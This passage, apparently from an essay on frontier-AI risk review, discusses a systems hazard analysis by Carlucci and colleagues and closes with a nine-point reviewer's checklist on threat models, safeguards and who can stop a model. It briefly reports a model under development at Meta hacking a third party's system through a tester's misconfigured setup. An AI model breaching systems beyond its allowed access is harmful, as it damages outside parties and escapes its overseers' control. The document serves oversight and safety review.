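One hazard Carlucci and colleagues identify is that a company's safeguards don't match a model's actual capabilities. Something very close to this happened in July. A framework based on thresholds relies on somebody measuring the model correctly and then applying the matching safeguards. A system analysis also covers what would happen if the measurement were wrong, and who would notice.

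Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents about a generic company, so a decision-maker they found missing may exist at a real company. They acknowledge that other analysts would probably find different hazards, and they don't estimate how likely the hazards they found are. This kind of system analysis also can't show when a model can help a novice make a virus.

Analysts can also miss risks by drawing the system's boundary too narrowly. Carlucci and colleagues included only the developer. But *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, reports that a model Meta was developing hacked a third party's system because an independent testing company had misconfigured its set-up. Reviewers should therefore include outside testers and cloud providers in the system. They should use the capability list to decide how strong the controls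 need to be, and the system analysis to check whether those controls would work.

### A reviewer's checklist

1. For each category, find out who is responsible for its threat models and when they last revised them.
2. Read the reasons for every rejected candidate and check whether they still hold. If there are no written reasons, treat the candidate as unreviewed.
3. Go through the past year's incidents and near misses, including those at other companies. Decide whether each failure lay in the list, the thresholds, the capability estimate, the model's propensities or the containment.
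4. Check that someone has tested at least one complete route that combines several categories.
5. Find out whether testers used groups of agents or only single ones.
6. Ask what open-ended testing found and which threat models changed as a result.
7. Have an outside expert write down the main routes to harm before seeing the developer's list, then compare the two.
8. For each safeguard, find out who can tighten it and who can stop the model. Compare how long they need with how quickly the model could cause harm.
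9. Write down the events that will trigger the next review early, and name someone outside the product team who can call it.
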